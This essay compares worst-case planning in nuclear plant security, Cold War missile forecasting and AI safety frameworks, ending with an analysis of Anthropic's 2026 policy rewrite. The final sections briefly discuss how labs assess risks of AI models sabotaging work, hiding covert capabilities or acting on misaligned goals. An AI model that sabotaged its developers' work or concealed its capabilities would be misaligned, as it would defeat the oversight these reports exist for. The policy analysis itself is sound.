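After GAO's criticism, the Secretary of Energy ordered a review of the threat that sites must be able to stop. DOE raised it again in October 2004 and gave sites until October 2008 to comply, according to GAO. There had been no new attack on an American nuclear site, but the intelligence estimate had been higher since January 2003, so DOE was probably catching up with that estimate rather than escalating. Fewer than half of eleven weapons sites were on course to meet the deadline, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *GAO Report Confirms POGO Report Citing DOE Failures on Nuclear Materials Storage*.

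Guarding fewer places is one way to meet a stronger threat. *Design Basis Threat*, a page from NNSA, the DOE agency that runs the weapons programme, explains that moving material to fewer sites would reduce the number of targets and the cost. The agency removed all its high-security material from Sandia National Laboratories in 2008 and planned to do the same at Lawrence Livermore by 2012.

DOE issued another version in November 2005. In August 2008 it replaced the whole approach with its *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008). The policy is classified, but the Project On Government Oversight's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures, DOE Adopts* (2008) reports, from the group's own sources, that requirements would vary between sites and fall at some. Lobsenz, writing in the trade press, thought DOE had designed the policy to let it lower protection where it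 judged the threat less severe than before.

| Date | Sites | Change in the assumed attack | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1993 | Commercial plants | Up: vehicle bomb added | Two incidents that year |
| April 2003 | Commercial plants | Up: more attackers and weapons, larger bomb | September 2001 attacks |
| March 2007 | Commercial plants | Up: several teams, more vehicle types, combined attacks | Review after 2001 and a 2005 law |
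| May 2003 | DOE weapons sites | Up, but mostly below the intelligence estimate | September 2001 attacks, limited by cost |
| October 2004 | DOE weapons sites | Up again | Review of the 2003 version |
| November 2005 | DOE weapons sites | Revised; details classified | Details classified |
| August 2008 | DOE weapons sites | Reportedly down at some sites | Reportedly, a lower threat at those sites |

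The 2008 change suggests that these requirements can come down. But because the descriptions of both the old and new attackers are secret, outsiders can't tell whether better intelligence justified the reductions or the department wanted to save money.

### Who should stop an aircraft?

The planners of the September 2001 attacks originally considered nuclear plants among other targets. The NRC nevertheless left attacks from the air out of its 2003 threat, saying that preventing them was mainly the federal government's responsibility. Plants only had to take readily available steps to limit the damage. DOE also relied on other agencies to stop an aircraft, but expected its sites to consider safer ways of storing material and to build protection into new facilities.

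This division of labour is sensible, because a power company can't shoot down an airliner, but it protects the public only if the government can stop the aircraft in time. GAO pointed out that some DOE sites are so close to airports or flight routes that they might get little warning, and military aircraft might have little chance to intercept. The operator may still be able to strengthen the building against an impact.

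The NRC eventually adopted that approach for new reactor designs but not for existing plants, where a stronger building would presumably cost far more. Westinghouse changed the concrete shield around one of its reactors to meet the new standard, but the NRC rejected the changed design and demanded modifications and tests, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025, the NRC proposed a conditional expiry date for the requirement.

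### Are the assumed attackers too weak?

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* (2014) argues that the NRC has sometimes made unrealistically modest assumptions about attackers. It recommends that intelligence agencies review those assumptions and that new reactors have better protection against attacks by land and water.

*Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a conference presentation by Kuperman and Kirkham (2013), estimated that commercial plants had to stop only five or six outside attackers, compared with about 20 at DOE sites and the 19 hijackers of September 2001. It added that the NRC left out rocket-propelled grenades and heavy sniper rifles, which DOE included.

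The 19 hijackers split into four teams of about five, one per aircraft, which weakens the comparison. NRC staff concluded that several such teams would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the NRC's number, but they stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

The NRC had committed to comparable protection for comparable facilities, yet it generally assumed a weaker attacker than DOE did for sites where the danger was the same, a release of radiation. The two agencies used similar intelligence on the number of attackers, so the difference in the weapons they assumed probably has more to do with what private companies could afford than with the intelligence.

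Kuperman and Kirkham also doubt that outside help would come in time. They estimate that a police tactical team would take an hour and a half to arrive, while attackers might need only minutes to cause a meltdown. DOE officials likewise expected any attack on their own sites to be over before help arrived.

Mock attacks test guards only against the attacker in the design basis threat. In the 1990s they revealed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, and by the Union of Concerned Scientists' count, more than 5 per cent of plants still failed on average after the NRC revised the programme. The group wants testers to measure how close each plant came to failing, which would help in the same way as knowing how much damage a wave slightly higher than a plant's sea wall would do. By 2006 the NRC had approved tests against stronger attackers, but only for plants that volunteered and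 had done well in the ordinary tests.

### Attackers who react

Another criticism is that a fixed design basis threat does not account for attackers who adapt. Bunn, Roth and Tobey observe in *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats* that past groups may have been small only because a small group was enough. If a site prepares for six attackers, the next group may bring ten, provided it can organise them without being caught.

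Bunn and colleagues describe a 2009 robbery in Västberga, Sweden. Thieves with automatic weapons landed a helicopter on a cash depot, broke in through the roof and blew open the vault. To delay pursuit, they had scattered spikes on the roads and left a fake bomb at the police heliport. Six years earlier, NRC staff had advised against including infiltration by air in the threat that nuclear sites must be able to stop, because terrorists had not used it much against fixed sites. The robbery shows how quickly a record of past attacks can become out of date, although the robbers were not terrorists and their target was not a reactor.

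Scott (2018) argues in *Design Basis Threat* that the method depends on the state's ability to predict threats, and that prediction becomes harder as threats take new forms. The IAEA's regular reviews help, but an attacker may adapt between them.

Game theory offers an alternative in which the defender tries to make every target equally unattractive. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to an attacker at one site and 200 at another. If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success at the first, the expected gain is 100. The defender can then save money on guards at the second site by accepting a 50 per cent chance of success there, because the expected gain is also 100.

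Kuperman and Kirkham reply that defenders can't know what attackers value. If success at the second site is actually worth 800 to them, the expected gain there is 400, and the defender has left the more attractive target weakly guarded. The approach would also require one authority to coordinate the defence of every possible target, nuclear or not. They conclude that the approach might waste more money than the design basis threat does.

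Kirkham and Kuperman recommend assuming the same attacker at every American site where a catastrophe is possible. In the working paper behind the talk, they argue that officials lack the reliable information to justify assuming weaker attackers at some of these sites (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013). Operators would defend against part of the threat and government forces against the rest, which would keep the limit on what companies must pay and make the government's share explicit. But a stolen nuclear weapon could do far more damage than a sabotaged reactor, so treating the two alike might divert money from the more dangerous sites.

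### A minimum for every country

Countries, especially poorer ones, may be unable to afford protection against the strongest credible attacker. Kuperman and Kirkham say that governments then either assume a much weaker attacker or fail to defend against the one they have described. One proposed remedy has three levels: the strongest credible non-state attacker, the strongest that a country can afford to stop, and a minimum that an international body sets. But lower protection in one country endangers others, because thieves could use stolen material anywhere. Publishing the levels would also show thieves where security was weakest.

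Bunn and colleagues propose a minimum set of threats that every country with weapons-usable material or a high-consequence nuclear site would have to defend against: a modest group of well-armed, well-trained outsiders able to split into teams, a well-placed insider, and the outsiders and insider working together, with cyberattacks included. Their main reason is that criminals and terrorists cross borders. Sweden would not have seemed especially dangerous, yet many of the Västberga robbers came from Serbia.

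The proposed minimum is meant to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Security that was good enough for Canada might be far too weak for Pakistan, so each government would still have to assess its own threats. The proposal wouldn't make protection cheaper, but countries that joined could offer money and technical help to those that needed it.

Bunn and colleagues argue that countries could describe a common minimum in general terms to address the concern that it might help attackers plan. They add that attackers with an insider's help would know more about a site than they could learn from any published standard. They don't expect governments to agree to a strict treaty soon, since an earlier amendment on nuclear security took decades to negotiate and bring into force. They suggest that a few countries with large stocks of weapons material make a political commitment and invite others to join. These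 countries would still need a way to show one another that they were meeting the minimum without revealing the details of their defences.

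## Did planning for the worst case drive the nuclear arms race?

Power companies can leave the threat from enemy states to the government, but the government has to plan for it itself. In the 1960s American planners had to decide how many nuclear weapons would deter the Soviet Union, and the answer depended on what the Soviet Union might build over the next ten years. Their preparations could also increase the threat, because a rival government may build more weapons when it sees its opponent prepare. Reactor designers don't have this problem with tsunamis, since raising a sea wall doesn't make the waves higher.

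### Expected and higher-than-expected threats

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, required that the United States be able to destroy an attacker as a functioning society, even after a surprise attack. He called this minimum "assured destruction". In *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft budget memorandum, he told President Johnson that the country must have this ability whatever it cost. He treated protecting American cities as a separate aim, to consider afterwards.

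McNamara's staff tested the planned forces twice. The first test used the expected threat from the national intelligence estimates, which projected 500 to 800 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1970, compared with 1,054 for the United States. The second test used a higher-than-expected threat. According to a document in the State Department's published records, planners designed this threat to take away the American ability to retaliate. They then looked for weapons that would restore that ability and worked out when development would have to begin.

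In 1965 the worst threat McNamara could identify was that the Soviet Union would put MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target) on its large SS-9 missiles, use them to destroy American missiles in their silos, and build a nationwide defence to shoot down the American missiles that survived. MIRVs alone could not stop retaliation, because they couldn't hit submarines at sea.

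McNamara had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing MIRVs. He took the idea from American engineers, who were developing them, and asked what would happen if the Soviets did too. His staff assumed that Soviet MIRVs would arrive as early as American ones, and chose pessimistic values for the reliability, explosive power and accuracy of Soviet weapons. The results were extremely sensitive to accuracy, so one cautious guess about it could change whether the land-based missiles survived in the calculations.

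The mood in the White House was similar. In December 1965, according to the State Department's summary of its records, the official Spurgeon Keeny reported that Soviet anti-missile systems posed no realistic threat to the United States, but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared".

McNamara did exclude threats he considered too unlikely. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the 1968 budget, he again described a combination of MIRVs and missile defence as the worst case worth preparing for. That combination would already have raised Soviet spending on strategic forces by about 40 per cent. He said more extreme threats were possible, but that Soviet technology and the cost to the Soviet Union made them too unlikely to justify further action.

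The assumed threat could also shrink. The 1965 draft assumed the Soviet Union would have 200 SS-9s with up to 15 warheads each by mid-1972, or as many as 3,000 in total. The 1966 version assumed 100 with six each, or 600 in total.

To meet this threat, McNamara recommended putting a new missile with MIRVs, Poseidon, on 31 submarines for $3.2 billion over five years. He also wanted MIRVs on 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in American silos, and decoys to confuse Soviet defences. The worst-case method that justified these expensive weapons also gave him grounds for refusing others. He studied ten additional submarines, a new ICBM, missile-carrying ships and a $5.3 billion defence for the silos, but decided that none needed a commitment yet. In 1965 he had recommended $27.3 billion for strategic forces over five years, when the armed services wanted $50.5 billion.

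### The missile gap

The best-known feared capability that turned out not to exist was the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase, wrote in a reply printed with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974) that intelligence analysts first estimated that the Soviet Union was capable of building about 150 ICBMs by 1961. American bombers and missiles then presented only about 50 targets, so a force of that size might have destroyed them in one attack.

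The analysts gradually switched from estimating what the Soviet Union could build to estimating what it intended to build, and their forecasts fell. Their main evidence came from U-2 spy planes, which had photographed only part of the country and found no large deployment. Alsop recalled that about 30 per cent of the analysts still feared a missile gap in October 1960, and John F. Kennedy warned of a gap in his presidential campaign that autumn. Photographs from the first spy satellites then settled the question, and by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers.

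Alsop still thought President Eisenhower had been wrong to do so little. He compared it to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded, and asked what chance of national destruction a government should accept. But the share of analysts who believed in the gap was not the probability that it existed, and a gap would not have made an attack certain. If there was a 30 per cent chance of a gap and, say, a 5 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would exploit it, the combined risk was 1.5 per cent. That is still enough to justify a lot of spending, especially on warning radars and on dispersing bombers to more bases. These measures would have made an attack less likely to succeed without making the United States much more threatening to the Soviet Union.

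The strategist Albert Wohlstetter adds in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that the gap concerned only ICBMs. American forecasters underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, by about as much as they overestimated ICBMs. They had also expected the first Soviet ICBM tests to come later than they did, and the embarrassment of Sputnik probably made them more inclined to overestimate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimates by exaggerating how many missiles he had.

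### McNamara's account of the spiral

In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara set out a general lesson he had drawn from the missile gap. In the opening part of *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, he defended cautious planning, saying that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He then described a force well above the minimum, with more than 2,200 weapons on alert bombers and missiles, when 400 would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

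Later in the speech, McNamara explained how the force had become so large. In 1961 the United States didn't know what the Soviet Union planned to build, so it prepared for the fastest build-up that Soviet factories could manage. The Soviet Union built more slowly than that, which left the United States with more warheads than it had planned or needed. Soviet planners then saw a force that might be able to strike first and disarm them, so they expanded their own. That expansion gave American planners a new worst case to prepare for. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". It can happen even when both governments are acting purely in self-defence, but only if each side's precautions look threatening to the other. It is not obvious that misuse filters on AI models meet that condition.

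McNamara had already used this reasoning to argue against building weapons. His memorandum for the 1968 budget examined a package of defences for American cities that would cost $19.8 billion to develop and install. The Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate by adding about 650 missiles, for roughly $20 billion over ten years. Against a smaller $10.3 billion package, it would need only 200 mobile missiles, costing about $10 billion. McNamara rejected both packages, partly because the United States would spend the money and end up not much safer. Yet in the San Francisco speech he also announced a limited missile defence against China, while warning of pressure to expand it.

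### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had turned a similar idea into mathematics between the world wars. Let x and y be the yearly arms spending of two countries. Richardson proposed that

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the two budgets change. The other letters are constants:

- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. If k is 0.1, every $10 billion that the second country spends pushes the first country's budget up by $1 billion a year.
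- a and b measure how strongly the cost of a country's own arms holds its spending back.
- g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that push spending up regardless of the other side's arms. They can be negative, if the countries are on good terms.

Spending stops changing when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these two equations gives the balance point:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

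If the first country departs from this balance by adding one unit of spending, the second will eventually add l/b units, because b times y has to rise by l. The first will then add k/a units for each of those, so one full round of reactions turns the original unit into kl/(ab) units. If ab is greater than kl, each round is smaller than the last and the countries return to the balance, but if kl is greater, each round is larger.

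The full solution confirms this. Any gap from the balance point is the sum of two terms that grow or shrink at rates r, where r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0. Both rates are negative only if ab exceeds kl.

In an invented example, a = b = 0.2, g = h = 2, and both countries start out spending $30 billion a year. The product ab is then 0.04. In the stable case, k = l = 0.1, so kl is 0.01. In the unstable case, k = l = 0.3, so kl is 0.09.

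| Year | Each country's spending, stable case | Each country's spending, unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 10 | $23.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 20 | $21.4 billion | $350 billion |

In the stable case, spending falls towards a balance of $20 billion. In the unstable case it never settles.

If both governments plan for the worst case by multiplying the true figure for the other's arms by m, the model's condition for stability becomes ab > m²kl. In the stable example, exaggerating by 50% raises the balance from $20 billion to $40 billion, but spending still settles. If both sides at least double the true figure, there is no balance. If each side instead adds a fixed amount to its estimate, only g and h increase, which raises the balance without making it unstable. Worst-case planning can therefore cause much unnecessary spending without causing an endless race.

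Wohlstetter objected that theorists like Richardson assumed an accelerating race and then found equations to produce one. In 1958 a study group at the National Planning Association calculated that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then need half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the entire American national product, and that the government, which had other uses for its money, would have given up long before then.

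A larger threat can even discourage a response, as it did when McNamara decided that a full defence of American cities would be futile. In Richardson's terms, k and a are not constants. A country's reaction to a threat (k) weakens when reacting looks hopeless, and the restraint imposed by cost (a) strengthens as spending grows.

### Did American forecasters overestimate?

Wohlstetter also tested the claim that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces. The Secretary of Defense gave Congress a statement each year with forecasts of Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter collected all the long-term forecasts from 1962 onwards that he could check by mid-1972, leaving out short-term forecasts about launchers already under construction. That gave him 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure, to compare with what the Soviet Union deployed.

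| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Low figure was too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint was too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High figure was too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

In 42 of the 51 cases, the Soviet Union deployed more than even the high figure. The forecasts look worse still if we exclude weapons that already existed at the time of each forecast, because the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint forecast and twice as many submarine missiles. In his memorandum for the 1968 budget, McNamara raised the estimate for mid-1968 to between 600 and 700 ICBM launchers, but by the Pentagon's own later count the Soviet Union already had 720 in October 1967.

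Wohlstetter also found that the American budget for strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974, an average drop of about 8 per cent a year after 1961. Official figures in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* also show a decline over a shorter period, from $9.11 billion for offensive strategic forces in the 1962 budget to $5.33 billion in the 1965 budget. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons also fell. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, but their average power fell by a factor of four and a half.

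This is strong evidence against a runaway race on the American side, but weaker evidence against McNamara's account of 1961. Wohlstetter's forecasts begin in 1962, just after the missile gap, and the United States settled the size of its missile force over the next few years. It had 854 ICBMs by mid-1965 and planned to stop at 1,054. Spending would have fallen after such a large purchase whether or not the purchase had been necessary. Much of the saving also came from retiring older weapons, including nearly 1,500 medium bombers.

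The United States and the Soviet Union could have been reacting to each other even though American spending fell while Soviet spending rose. In the stable version of Richardson's model, each country responds to the other's spending. If the first starts at $40 billion and the second at $5 billion, the first initially cuts its budget by $5.5 billion a year while the second raises its own by $5 billion.

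### The weapons that worst cases did produce

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control, replied that Wohlstetter had attacked a claim no serious analyst had made, that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. In their view, the United States tended to be surprised by Soviet inventions, then expected mass production too soon, and then was surprised again by how long production continued. They also objected that he had counted missiles and bombers but ignored their quality. American officials had expected Soviet MIRVs, accurate missiles and large missile defences much earlier than they appeared, if they appeared at all, and had used those expectations to justify new American weapons.

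Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, gave the best example of an overestimate contributing to the arms race. He recalled an estimate from the 1960s that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. Partly to overwhelm that expected defence, the United States put multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on its Poseidon and Minuteman missiles. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

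Comparing the assumptions in McNamara's 1965 draft with what happened supports both sides of this argument.

| | Assumption in the 1965 draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1,550 by 1975, in the larger of two hypothetical threats | About 1,600 finished or under construction in 1972 |
| SS-9 missiles with MIRVs | 200 by mid-1972 | None by then; tests on newer missiles by 1974 |
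| Long-range anti-missile interceptors | 2,400 by mid-1972 | Fewer than 100 by 1974 |

Even in a case they considered much worse than expected, the planners underestimated the number of Soviet missiles, but they greatly overestimated Soviet missile defence and MIRVs. The extra caution was useful for a time. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on missile defence, McNamara noted that Soviet ICBMs had exceeded the latest intelligence estimate but not the higher-than-expected case on which the American programme was based.

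Nitze also thought the missing interceptors were never built because the Soviet Union had abandoned plans for a large missile defence that American MIRVs would have made useless. If so, the forecast was reasonable when the analysts made it, and the American response prevented it from coming true. But Halperin and Stone pointed out that McNamara asked Congress in 1967 to assume a missile defence around major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, and repeated this in 1968. Within a year, almost all intelligence analysts agreed that the larger of the two suspected systems could not stop missiles at all, but the United States kept its MIRVs.

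### Team B

Wohlstetter had warned against replacing underestimates with overestimates, but his articles strengthened a campaign that did roughly that. Critics of the CIA argued that it was too complacent about the Soviet Union. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let groups of outside experts, known as Team B, study the same secret material as its analysts and write competing assessments.

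The most influential group, which included Nitze, worked under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. It argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It said the CIA had concentrated on counting weapons and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The second criticism had some merit. Wohlstetter had found the same assumption behind the low forecasts of the 1960s, when officials thought the Soviet Union would be satisfied with enough missiles to destroy a few American cities.

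Team B's specific estimates were inaccurate. It projected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union actually had. It also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the United States had failed to see. If planners accept this kind of argument, a lack of evidence can never lower their estimate of a threat. After the government declassified the report, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, concluded that nearly all of its criticisms of the official estimates had been wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

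In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's forecasts between 1974 and 1986 had also consistently overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Taken with Wohlstetter's results, this suggests that American forecasters underestimated the Soviet buildup for about a decade and then overestimated it. A theory that relies on either constant overestimation or constant complacency therefore can't explain both periods.

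### The dispute since the Cold War

In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne reject the idea that the United States led an arms race to which others merely reacted. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours modernising US nuclear forces, and present it as relevant to the debate over modernisation. They accept that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other, but say they found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and several of the former officials interviewed for the study quoted this remark.

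The interviews are weak evidence, because many of these officials had helped to run or defend the programmes. The historical studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite are more useful. One, written for the Pentagon in 1995, found that the Soviet Union responded to American technological advances, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own arms industry. Factory managers and ministries wanted steady production whatever the Americans did. An official Pentagon history of 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and concluded that no general theory fitted the facts, whether based on action and reaction, a fixed Soviet plan or the momentum of technology.

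The evidence supports a narrower claim than the spiral McNamara described. Fear of a missile gap probably made the American missile force of the 1960s larger, and fear of Soviet missile defences helped to produce MIRVs. The Soviet Union may have responded to both. But American strategic spending fell for more than a decade while Soviet forces grew, and forecasters often underestimated that growth, so exaggerated fear can't have driven the whole competition. Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to American forces.

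### What satellites and treaties changed

Satellites let American analysts replace some assumptions with counts. An ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to build, and a submarine with its missiles took about two and a half, so analysts could see most new launchers well before they were ready. Wohlstetter found that the midpoint of their estimates for launchers already under construction was, on average, 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. The large errors came from launchers that the Soviet Union had not yet started. Satellite photographs could not show what Soviet leaders would decide the next year, or how many warheads would fit on the missile inside a silo.

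Treaties could limit some of those future decisions. In 1972 the two countries agreed to build no more than 200 anti-missile interceptors each, and they halved that limit two years later. American planners no longer had to prepare for thousands of interceptors unless the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and a nationwide defence would have been hard to hide. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither government would have accepted limits it couldn't check, so both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

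The launcher agreement didn't restrict MIRVs. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970, partly to defeat a Soviet missile defence that the 1972 treaty then prohibited, and it kept them after that reason disappeared. The Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s, so part of the threat that McNamara's planners had invented in 1965 became real about ten years later. Since satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified, used a cautious counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. Both sides would still assume the worst about each of these missiles, but the treaty limited their number.

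## Have the requirements in AI safety frameworks escalated?

Requirements in AI safety frameworks have not kept growing the way reactor requirements did in the 1970s. Since 2023 Anthropic has mostly kept or strengthened its existing protections, but it has withdrawn its most demanding promises about future models. Its policy is the most useful one to track, because other companies modelled theirs on it and Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version.

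### What the higher levels demanded

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, says people generally took the higher levels to mean protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The higher levels might also have meant building misuse filters that state-backed teams couldn't get around.

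These demands would apply once a model could give substantial help to a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would have these abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or offering models only in very limited settings. On RAND's scale, protection against states starts at about SL4.

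Anthropic also argued that meeting such demands unilaterally could make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was planning for a bad case about its rivals, as it does about its models when it sets safeguards.

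Anthropic had expected from the start that the later levels would require protection against states, and had hoped that governments would help by the time its models reached them. The difficulty arose because its models came closer to those levels and the help didn't arrive, not because the requirements escalated.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
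|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied pause in training and release | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves, roughly SL4 | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections for biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned behaviour | Threshold removed |
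| Reporting | Reports on particular models and their safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Future work | Safeguards specified for levels ahead | Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the new policy also starts from a lower standard. Anthropic promises to go higher only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors didn't match it.

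The two standards appear side by side in the current version. A model reaches the threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself promises protections as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations to help governments detect such threats early.

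Anthropic's removal of the entry-level researcher threshold deserves more suspicion than it has received. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, just when it might have started to constrain the company.

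The change made less practical difference than one would expect from the dates. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new policy also makes sabotage by AI systems a separate risk category that every Risk Report must discuss. But the old rule required Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risk to an acceptable level, whereas a Risk Report only has to describe the risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

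### Did the old rules reward silence?

Karnofsky's main complaint is that Anthropic chose its safeguards by asking what protections would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could build them in time. Staff then had to judge, from ambiguous evidence, whether a model had reached a threshold with extremely expensive consequences. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that the model falls short.

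Suppose, using invented figures, that failing to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold would eventually cost a company 100 in lost trust and legal trouble. If declaring it means adding filters that cost 10, the company gains by declaring whenever it thinks a crossing is more than 10 per cent likely. If declaring it means a pause that costs 80, that figure rises to 80 per cent. A stricter requirement can therefore delay protection, even if nobody lies about the test results.

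Karnofsky argues that companies respond better to goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is the filters that stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. Those filters needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have built anything as robust without the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth so much effort. The ASL-3 security standard worked less well because staff could interpret it as either easy or out of reach.

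Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as much firmer. Some said employees had told them it would bind the company even when inconvenient, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of such promises. He had never expected companies to pause voluntarily for long, and he now thinks pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors recruit and raise money. He still thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

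The critics also objected to the idea that careful companies must keep up with careless ones. They said a company is careful because of what it does, so one that speeds up to match a careless rival has become less careful too. Anthropic could reply that it still has better filters and publishes more than most companies, but that reply gets weaker each time it gives up a safeguard to stay competitive.

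Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They consider three options for Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used an escape clause when the time came, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer this third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also list promises that Anthropic could have added with little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

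Anyone who must declare something that brings burdensome requirements has a reason not to declare it, which is why a nuclear plant's owner doesn't decide alone whether the plant is safe enough. Dropping the requirement would remove this incentive, but an outside judge would weaken it and leave the requirement in place. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports, and that it is treating outside review as an experiment. Williams and Freund respond that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them, and that until they exist the company is assessing its own work.

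The new reports give outsiders specific claims to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misaligned behaviour in numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached one of the thresholds that had worried Karnofsky. The old policy's highest research threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 kept this threshold and expressed it as two years of progress in one year, the measure the company had already used.

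If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit three times as productive, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold, because the gains multiply. Observing or expecting this rate can meet the threshold, provided automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

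In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI assistance, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace in Anthropic's sense, because ninefold progress is what two years at threefold would produce. But the overall rate hasn't changed, so the revised threshold isn't met. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate might just continue. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to define.

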